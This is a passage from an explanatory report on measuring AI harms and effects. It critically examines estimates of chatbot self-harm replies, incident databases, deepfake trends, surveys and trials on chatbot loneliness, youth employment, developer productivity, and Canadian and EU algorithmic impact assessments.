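Exposure tripled and harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per exposure fell by about 45%. The paper prints the division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its answer, 0.55, is right. This trend falls in the Mitigating category because the average conversation became safer, even though the number of harmful ones grew.

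The team then ran a simulation to show how firm the category is. They assumed that each harm total could be off by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. For harm in 2025, this means the true figure should lie between 2 and 8 million. A program draws random values from these ranges many times and classifies each draw. With these inputs, harm per exposure falls in roughly 82% of draws and rises in roughly 14%. The program subtracts the second share from the first, divides the resulting 68% among the named categories, and labels the remainder Unclassifiable. The published weights are 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating. For self-driving cars, where the crash count is much firmer, the same procedure gave 91% Mitigating.

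The factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgements, and different factors would give different weights. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the team calculated the harm from the exposure. For these reasons, 58.6% should not be read as the probability that chatbots became safer.

Nearly everything in the estimate comes from OpenAI. The company's 0.15% covers only explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is narrower than seeking support over suicidal thoughts, so it probably misses many relevant conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied this rate to every week of both years and to every company's chatbot, so their exposure estimate grows only because the number of users grows. The technology news site The Decoder multiplied the same 0.15% by the roughly 800 million weekly users there were then and got 1.2 million people. The higher figure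 for a billion users is not evidence that users have become more or less likely to bring up suicide.

The 0.15% has no effect on harm per exposure, because it multiplies both totals and cancels out. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes from the assumed shares of bad replies, weighted by how many people were using chatbots in each month. The team took those shares from OpenAI's tests, for which OpenAI had picked conversations likely to draw out bad replies. OpenAI warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so a rate of 60% is almost certainly too high for ordinary conversations about self-harm.

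The size of the improvement is also uncertain. OpenAI reported that 77% of replies from the earlier version of GPT-5 and 91% from the newer one complied with its guidelines in the self-harm test, close to the 80% and 92% in the estimate. The figure for the older GPT-4o is rougher because OpenAI gave some results only as charts or relative changes, and it published nothing for the models before that. The shares in the estimate imply that the newer GPT-5 gave 87% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, but clinicians who compared the two models' replies found 52% fewer. OpenAI also estimated that undesired answers in live traffic fell by 65% as it rolled out the new model and other safeguards, so the estimate is probably right that ChatGPT improved.

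Applying ChatGPT's rate of bad replies to other companies' chatbots is harder to justify. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so a growing part of the estimate covers products without any data of their own. Anthropic has its own evaluations for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and its chatbot Claude has a banner that directs people to helplines. Its rate of bad replies may have differed from ChatGPT's in any given month. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users to 45 million, and its characters tend to agree with users, many of whom are teenagers. If replies there got worse, an average based on ChatGPT would not reflect the change.

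Annual totals also hide changes within the year. The paper's own inputs imply that bad conversations peaked at around 600,000 a month in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024, when chatbots had about a seventh as many users. The claim that total harm grew is true for 2025 as a whole but not for the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

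### Checking the incident record against California's collision reports

The self-harm estimate has no independent count to test it against, but California has one for self-driving car collisions. Companies that test the cars there must report any collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports to find out how much the AIID's news-based record can show about a changing risk.

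Their framework follows a type of harm over its whole life, as health agencies follow an epidemic. It has six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence, which may only mean that nobody has noticed.
2. Rare occurrence.
3. Rapid expansion, when incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated, a persistently high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated, a lower rate with less severe harm.
6. Rare and mitigated.

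A harm can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. The phases are meant to guide policy, from simple monitoring at the start to mandatory reporting and audits when a harm is spreading.

The paper compares monthly counts of AIID incidents and Californian collisions from January 2019 to February 2025. It gives this period as 85 months, although those dates span 74. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions.

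The correlation between the two series was r = 0.123. r ranges from −1, when one series always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they always rise and fall together in proportion, and 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one series that the other can account for, here about 1.5%. Since news can lag behind events, the team also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The highest correlation, at two months, was only 0.199, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

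Next they assigned every month a phase twice, once from each series. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%, given how often each series fell into each phase. Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. Much of the disagreement arose because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, whereas California had at least one collision every month.

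Incident counts based on news coverage can rise while collisions fall. In October 2023 the operator Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell from six to eight a month to near zero, but the AIID's count rose slightly over the following months because journalists were writing about Cruise.

The comparison is a little unfair because the database's 75 self-driving incidents include cars outside California, Teslas with a human driver in charge, and a case about the Waze navigation app during a wildfire. Limiting the comparison to the kinds of incidents both records cover might improve the agreement, but would leave even fewer incidents to work with.

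Even a complete record of collisions can't show how safe autonomous driving is without the number of miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile drifted down. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents reflect growth in driving rather than worsening safety. The evidence is weak, because random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time if there were no real trend (p = 0.274). The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone. The federal crash reports that Mengesha and colleagues used are better evidence of a falling rate.

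Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models cannot determine the phase of a risk from AIID data alone. They propose that panels of experts do so, much as health authorities declare an epidemic, using the models as one input. An expert on self-driving cars would know which companies operate in which cities, when they expanded, and whether a cluster of stories reflects one crash or many. The team also wants a procedure because people evidently want these declarations and will treat an informal remark as one if nothing better is available. In early 2026, an AIID blog post said that fraud using deepfakes had become "a default business model", and four days later *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

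The evidence that panels would do better is thin, and the paper doesn't report using one. Instead, it uses its own analysis of the AIID reports to identify three turning points: Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's appearance in the record in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This was not a blind test, because the collision data was available in the same study. The paper also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents reflect miles driven. But a panel would need to find out whether harm per mile has changed. The paper acknowledges that its reasoning detects changes in deployment and not in the underlying risk.

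### Deepfakes without a denominator

Abraham and colleagues analyzed the AIID's 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so they used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a substitute for exposure. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The team added up the stars of eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months, and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for publicity.

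The analysis found 60 quiet months and then, from March 2022, 43 months of raised risk, labelled "endemic unmitigated". The raw counts did not surge until 2023. A low period followed by a high one also appeared under a range of other assumptions, but the timing was less stable. In a rerun with different rates of decay for old stars, the main break came in September 2021 or February 2022.

Stars are a poor measure of use. Someone who stars a tool may never run it, or may run it a thousand times. A gang that pays for a commercial voice-cloning service adds no stars. If people moved from free code to easy phone apps, the number of deepfakes could rise sharply while the stars hardly changed, and the method would make the extra use look like greater danger. It could also understate the danger if a tool became famous among programmers who never publish a deepfake.

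The effect of this choice is clearest in 2025. From February to September, the AIID averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest in the series. Because the number of stars, the denominator, had also increased, the adjusted risk was close to its historical average, and one version of the analysis placed these months in the "rare mitigated" phase. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the number of stars had just grown faster than the incident count.

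The main label also depended on judgement. Under the paper's six-phase rules, the whole period since March 2022 would be "endemic mitigated", but the authors chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no outside measure that had reduced the risk in a lasting way. That caution is reasonable, but it means the label can't serve as separate evidence that policy has failed. The adjusted risk isn't quite a rate either. The model that predicts the number of incidents includes a curve over time, so "excess risk" means a departure from that curve.

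The paper credits one intervention, a change to TikTok's rules in August 2020, with a statistically significant fall in risk. But the AIID was recording only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around then, and the comparison used three months on either side of the change. Each side would typically contain about one incident, which is far too few to judge a policy by.

### Attacks, unknown denominators and changing habits

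Exposure is especially hard to measure when people cause harm on purpose. Scammers don't report their unanswered calls the way a car company logs its miles. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify investment scams that use deepfakes but had to abstain. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, when losses reached US$8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the true number was probably higher, since victims often cannot tell when AI was used. The AIID's entries for 2025 implied anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims.

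The team could divide complaints by the number of people scammers might reach, about 249 million American adults who use the internet. But that number has barely changed since 2023, so the rate would rise about as fast as the complaints themselves. The number of attempted scams would be a useful denominator, but nobody knows it. The team suspects that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would make the trajectory Mitigating, but doesn't think the evidence is good enough to say so.

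The method failed in a similar way for cyberattacks on large financial firms. An annual survey by the telecoms company Verizon recorded 117 data breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisations that contribute data to Verizon change from year to year, and most of the breaches involved firms of unknown size. Large firms also have little reason to report unsuccessful attacks.

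Denominators can be missing even when no attacker is hiding them. Calculating the rate of wrongful arrests from mistaken face-recognition matches requires the number of searches, but nobody systematically counts how many American state and local police run, even though police are public authorities. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate only the share of jurisdictions that use the technology, about 27% in 2024, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%. That share would stay the same if a police department went from ten searches a year to ten thousand.

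The share of harms that get reported matters less if it stays constant. One American study found that about 4.8% of people who fall for mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints body. If that share is the same in two successive years, there will be about twenty times as many victims as complaints in both, but complaints will still rise or fall in proportion to the number of victims. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods instead of trusting either total. If the share doubled, however, complaints would double even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

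Reporting of AI harms has probably not been that steady. The FBI gave AI its own section in the annual report for the first time in 2025, the AIID's editors went back through old Kosovan news in 2026, and journalists have learned what to look for from lawsuits against chatbot companies. Statistical corrections fix only part of this. Abraham and colleagues could adjust for late reports, since 97.7% of recent deepfake incidents reached the database within four months. Their adjustment for publicity was much less certain. A typical increase in Google searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the result was not statistically significant, and searches may rise because there are more deepfakes.

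For some harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend replacing incident reports with surveys and with data from the companies that run the systems. Sexual deepfakes may be so common that a population survey would measure them better, and conversations about self-harm are too private for most people to report.

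## Measuring effects that no incident report shows

If AI leads a software company to hire eight junior programmers in a year instead of ten, two people miss out on a job, but nobody can say which two, and no rejection letter will give AI as the reason. An incident database can't capture this loss because there is no specific event to record. The same is true when a teenager gradually sees less of friends, or a newspaper reader trusts photographs a little less each year. Scientific American reported a concern that junior developers who rely too much on AI may struggle to understand the code they have generated, but nobody files an incident report about a skill they never learned.

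Effects that no incident report shows appear only in totals, which change for many reasons. Firms cut graduate hiring when interest rates rise, and people were lonely before chatbots existed. Researchers can therefore learn little about AI from a count of lonely people or unemployed graduates unless they have a baseline, and most of the work in this field goes into finding a credible one.

### What company usage data count

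OpenAI and Anthropic both publish statistics on what people do with their chatbots. The conversations are private, so the companies use language models rather than employees to read them.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) traced the product's growth from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it, and classified a sample of users' messages. After software removed personal details, a model labelled each message by its topic, what the user wanted, which job task it resembled, whether it concerned work, and whether the user seemed satisfied. The researchers saw only the labels, not the messages. They checked the classifiers on a public collection of chatbot conversations by comparing the results with human judgements. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% in about a year.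 The sample excluded users who had told OpenAI not to train on their chats and those who gave their age as under 18, so it can't show how teenagers use ChatGPT.

Anthropic's Economic Index does something similar for Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. The questions covered the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much freedom Claude had, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. The success measure needs particular caution because Claude is grading its own work. A user may also be satisfied with an answer and discover the next day that it was wrong, which the transcript won't show.

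Editions of the index are also hard to compare. For the March edition, Anthropic sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February and compared them with data from November 2025. It released Claude Opus 4.6 at about the same time, so the sample may partly reflect people trying out the new model. For the June edition, Anthropic sampled at a higher rate, added a classifier for what each conversation produced, and broke the data down by month. These changes make the index more informative, but a reader who finds a difference between the March and June editions has to work out whether users' behavior or Anthropic's methods changed.

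Usage data can supply the exposure figures that incident counts lack, but it doesn't measure the effects of that use. If Claude drafts a thousand job applications, nobody can tell from the logs whether the applicants would have written them anyway or whether anyone got the job. Each company also has data only on its own customers, so when someone switches from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic records more use even though the person's work may have barely changed. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions, and in April 2026 it began surveying users about their work and expectations.

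### What surveys can compare

Chatterji and colleagues classed about 2% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection. Surveys suggest that a much larger share of people use chatbots for company. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The figures needn't conflict, even apart from the difference in age. The survey counts people, so it fully counts someone who asks for homework help every day and talks about a breakup once, even though very few of that person's messages are about relationships.

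Survey results can depend as much on how a question is worded as on how people behave. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". It counted anyone who had used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes, which would include many people who would never call a chatbot a companion. Comparing this 27% with Gallup's 33% therefore doesn't show a trend, or even whether young people use AI companions more.

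To measure change, a pollster has to ask the same question, in the same way, of samples drawn from the same population. Polls should also take place at the same time of year. Switching from telephone interviews to online surveys can change the answers, since people may admit to more when no interviewer is listening. The same wording can also change in meaning, because "using AI" brought different products to mind in 2023 than it does now.

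YouGov (2026) found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while people's use of chatbots became more personal. With 1,000 respondents in each wave, sampling error alone would rarely produce a change of more than about four points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is poor evidence that chatbots helped. Only 15% of Australians said they had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot, so chatbots would have had to end loneliness for two-thirds of that group to explain the whole fall.

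In the Gallup results, by contrast, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, using chatbots may keep them from spending time with others, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. The researchers wrote that they could not tell which from their findings. Statisticians can compare respondents of the same age, sex and country, but can't adjust for a circumstance that nobody asked about.

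Following the same people over time helps somewhat. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. This design can show whether people become lonelier after turning to chatbots or were lonely first. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported the result with the headline claim that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier", which is stronger than this design can support. A failing marriage, for example, could lead someone to start confiding in a chatbot in March and also make them loneliest in June, after they move out. The researchers recorded major life events too, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

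### A randomised trial of chatbots and loneliness

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. The comparison group provides the baseline.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial on loneliness. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject). Participants sent more than 300,000 messages and filled in questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

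At first, talking to the chatbot by voice seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on it than using text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. The most widely reported result was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

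That last result is open to the same objection as Gallup's. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the subject matter, but participants decided how long to chat beyond the minimum, and lonelier people may have chatted longer.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare voice with text but can't show whether using ChatGPT leaves people lonelier than not using it. Any change in average loneliness over the four weeks could have come from the season or the researchers' attention. Adding a group that spent five minutes a day writing a diary would have helped a great deal. Four weeks of mostly short chats is also weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day over many months, who are probably most at risk.

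### Young workers and the payroll records

Nobody can randomly assign AI to occupations, so economists use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare how much two groups changed over the same period, one that AI probably affects and one that it affects less.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper uses published ratings made with GPT-4 to rank occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks, and divides them into five groups. The table shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups and the three least exposed, set to 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

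| Jobs held by workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed to AI | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Less exposed to AI | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −21 |

The exposed jobs alone fell by 11%, from 100 to 89, while the other jobs grew by 10%. If the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate, they would stand at 110. They are 21 points below that, a shortfall of about 19% (21 ÷ 110).

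The calculation measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same pace without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Suppose a slump in office hiring would have limited growth in the exposed jobs to 2% even without AI. The baseline would then be 102, and the shortfall 13%. No data can prove what would have happened, but researchers can check whether the two groups grew at the same pace before AI came into use.

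Youth employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, then fell by about 30. Some of that fall was the end of a pandemic boom. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that such a correction should have stopped once the gap returned to its old level in late 2022. Instead, the fall continued for more than three years after that, by another 17 points.

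Education is a bigger difficulty, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from about 18 points to 9. In the sample that starts in 2021, the adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant. The smaller figures are better estimates of AI's effect if young graduates have had a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

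The ADP firms also differ from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2-point estimate was compatible with no gap.

AI may also affect the comparison group. If it pushes some young people out of programming and into care work, the comparison counts them twice, once as a loss in the more exposed jobs and once as a gain in the less exposed ones. Out of every 100 young workers in November 2022, 57 were in the more exposed jobs and 43 were in the less exposed ones. The first group then shrank by about 6 and the second grew by about 4. In the extreme case where all 4 of those added workers would have taken more exposed jobs without AI, AI would have cut employment in those jobs by about 8%, not 19%.

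Other findings suggest that AI contributes to the gap. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, not more people leaving, and is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, according to Anthropic's usage data. A general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce this combination. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the gap as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect, and their summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) warns against treating any single study as definitive.

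The replies have not settled the matter. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which also produced the payroll study, summarises several of them. Lambert and Schindler also found less junior hiring in exposed jobs but attributed it to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that method to ADP data as closely as they could and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not, and found that junior employment fell sharply in the adopters. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and employment overall. This is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no economy-wide job losses.

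The result hardest to reconcile with a strong effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. According to the Stanford lab, they did see the same pattern by age as in the United States, but the changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged AI use. This suggests another cause, at least in Denmark. The 2% limit is an average across workers, so the effect on a small group could be larger. RFBerlin, the institute that published the paper, also released a summary under the same title (2026), which quotes Humlum as saying that headline job and wage numbers don't show a transformation already under way in how people work.

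The payroll study's headline measure has also changed between versions. The first version reported a 13% decline, using a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. The 2026 version reports 19%, using the simpler calculation above. That calculation gives a shortfall of 15% for July 2025, so the shortfall has since grown by four percentage points, not the six-point difference between the headline figures.

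### Programmers write far more code and release a little more software

In programming, the measured effect of AI can depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they began using AI coding tools. The study matched each one with a developer who had been similarly active in the previous 12 weeks and had submitted code on the corresponding date a year earlier. It used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

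The first generation of tools suggests code as the developer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the third works on a task alone. The table gives the estimated combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | After adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
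| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

A company selling a coding tool and a sceptic could both quote this table truthfully, if the company used the first row and the sceptic used the last. The commonly cited increase of 180% refers to commits, and the 30% refers to releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases further down the table to the work that people still have to do. AI speeds up writing code, but people review the changes and decide what to ship, and they have not become much faster at that.

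Releases still don't show whether anyone benefits, so the team looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, though hardly at all on one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take time to find good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and also exclude software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit might be.

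The estimates have weaknesses too. Comparing 2025 with 2024 counts anything else that made programmers more active in 2025 as an effect of AI. People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a burst of work. To test for this, the team applied the same method to two coding tools that don't use AI and found very small effects, which is reassuring.

The percentages are averages of each person's change, so a part-time hobbyist counts as much as a prolific professional. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although their combined output rose by only about 11%. The figure for releases also covers far fewer people, because the method only includes developers who had at least one release before adoption. For GitHub's autonomous agent, the estimate for commits includes 57,377 adopters and the estimate for releases includes 7,335.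 Some of the drop between those two rows could be due to this difference in which developers they include.

Randomised trials offer a partial check. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. A random subset of the 4,867 developers got an early autocomplete tool and completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. The GitHub study's estimate of 36% more commits with autocomplete falls within that range, although commits and completed tasks are different measures. A smaller trial by Becker and colleagues in 2025 found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. The tools have improved a lot since then, and results for one generation of tools are a poor guide to the effects of the next.

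### What a statistician would need every year

An outside statistician could update the app-store figures without help from any AI company. Repeating the rest of the GitHub study would be harder because it would take more than copies of the public code. Demirer and colleagues used confidential Microsoft records to find out when people first used GitHub's Copilot tools.

Usage data should at least come from a sample drawn the same way each year, and be accompanied by the total numbers of users and conversations and a list of who was left out. Companies should improve their classifiers, but each time they do, they would need to run the old and new versions on the same conversations and publish both results, so that readers don't mistake a change of method for a change in behaviour. Outsiders could test each new classifier on a fixed set of hand-labelled conversations, used with the users' consent.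 The statistician would also need the dates when the company changed the model or its default settings.

Measuring these effects requires data about people as well as their messages. In Denmark, for example, researchers have linked survey answers about chatbot use to official records of jobs and pay. A company could contribute each consenting user's start date, age group, country and monthly hours of use. Researchers could analyse these data in a secure facility that releases only totals. The law in each country determines whether researchers can demand such data or must ask for it.

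The most useful contribution would be a record of random assignments. Companies ran the trials that Cui and colleagues analysed as part of their ordinary business. If a chatbot company first gives a new memory feature to a random tenth of its users, the statistician needs to know who was in that tenth. Both groups also need to answer the same questions about loneliness before the feature arrives and again a year later. The company would have to withhold the feature from some users for that year, which it may be unwilling to do if the feature is popular.

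## How impact assessments are designed, and whether they work

An impact assessment is a structured forecast of whom an AI system may affect and how, with a plan for dealing with the harms. Organisations usually write one before they put the system into use, whereas surveys, payroll records and incident reports describe AI's effects only after people have begun to use it. The organisation that wants the system normally writes the assessment itself. Its staff know most about the plans, but they also have an interest in a reassuring answer.

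### The steps of an assessment

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed how much damage a model can do when a benefits office uses it to pick out claims for fraud checks.

The office first has to decide whether it needs an assessment. Under most rules, this depends on the kind of decision involved. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal system is in scope if it makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Without the words "or supports", the office could avoid an assessment by arguing that a caseworker makes the real decision.

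Staff then describe the system and its use. They record what data the model takes in, who supplied it, which version they will run, how many claims it will screen, and what a caseworker does with a flagged claim. That last detail can matter more than the model itself, because a flag that stops a payment affects the claimant much more than one that moves the claim up a reading list.

Staff next identify the people affected. Claimants are the obvious group, but a stopped payment also affects their children, and some people may give up money they are owed because they fear an investigation. For each group, staff list the possible harms, such as a late payment, a false accusation or a leak of private information. If they overlook a group, they will probably overlook its harms too.

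Staff rate each harm by likelihood and severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Severity usually depends on how badly a harm hurts each person, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. For example, an office can make up for a payment that arrives three days late more easily than for an eviction. Likelihood is harder to judge because nobody has used the system yet, so the best evidence is often a pilot or another office's experience with a similar model.

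The office can then choose remedies, such as limiting how long a check can delay a payment, having a caseworker review every flag, or dropping the project. Dropping it is much easier before the office has signed a contract, which is a good reason to start the assessment early. A senior official approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. Some rules also require the office to publish the result. Staff should repeat the assessment when the model, the claimants or the use of the flags changes.

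### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments answer a fixed set of questions, and the resulting score determines their duties. The questions are in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how the federal government manages itself. The current version, dated May 2026, has 106 questions.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
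|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If a department earns less than 80% of the mitigation points, its current score is the same as its raw score. If it earns 80% or more, which takes 62 of the 77 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score:

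current score = raw score × 0.85

Suppose the fraud model has a raw score of 93 out of 169, or 55%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 79, or 47%, which is Level II. (Taking off 15 percentage points instead of 15% of the score would give 40%, also Level II.) With 61 points, the score stays at 55%, so a single mitigation point can change what the department has to do.

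The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level. The table lists some of the main ones from the April 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | None |
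| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

In the example, the reduction means the model could refuse a claim without any human involvement, and the deputy head would no longer have to approve its use. Staff would no longer need a training course, only documentation about the system. These are large concessions for measures that exist mostly on paper when the department fills in the form. The directive has changed since 2023. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 aimed to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability.

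The reduction doesn't always change the level. A system with a raw score of 70% would fall to 59.5% and stay at Level III, because only raw scores up to about 59% can drop from Level III to Level II. A wider range of raw scores, from 76% to about 88%, can drop from Level IV to Level III.

Another odd feature of the scoring is that a department must "select the lowest score option" when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes the system look safer. Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase, when they know least, and again before the system goes live. The second round should fill many of the gaps if departments have found the answers by then.

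Adding up points also lets low risks in one area offset high risks in another. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions would get 52 points from them, or 31% of the total available. If it had no other risk points, it would be at Level II. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but the example shows how much the scoring can dilute a serious effect on people. A department could also earn the reduction without any points for consultation, because the other mitigation questions offer 67 of the 77 points.

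Departments must publish the final results, so outsiders can examine them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload show a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. The mitigation score was too low to reduce the raw score. At Level I, the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify claimants. Readers can see and question the department's answers, but the form doesn't show whether the tool later delayed anyone's payment.

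Scores from different years are also hard to compare. A 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the scoring has changed as well, and that the officials in charge call the tool a work in progress. Improving the questions is sensible, but a lower average score could then result from changes to the form rather than from safer systems.

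### The EU's assessment of fundamental rights

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a deployer describes in writing how its use of a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The assessment produces no score to determine which duties apply.

The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure. Most private employers that screen job applicants with AI are also outside it, although the act classes such software as high-risk. According to the amended text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the assessment must contain:

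- a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

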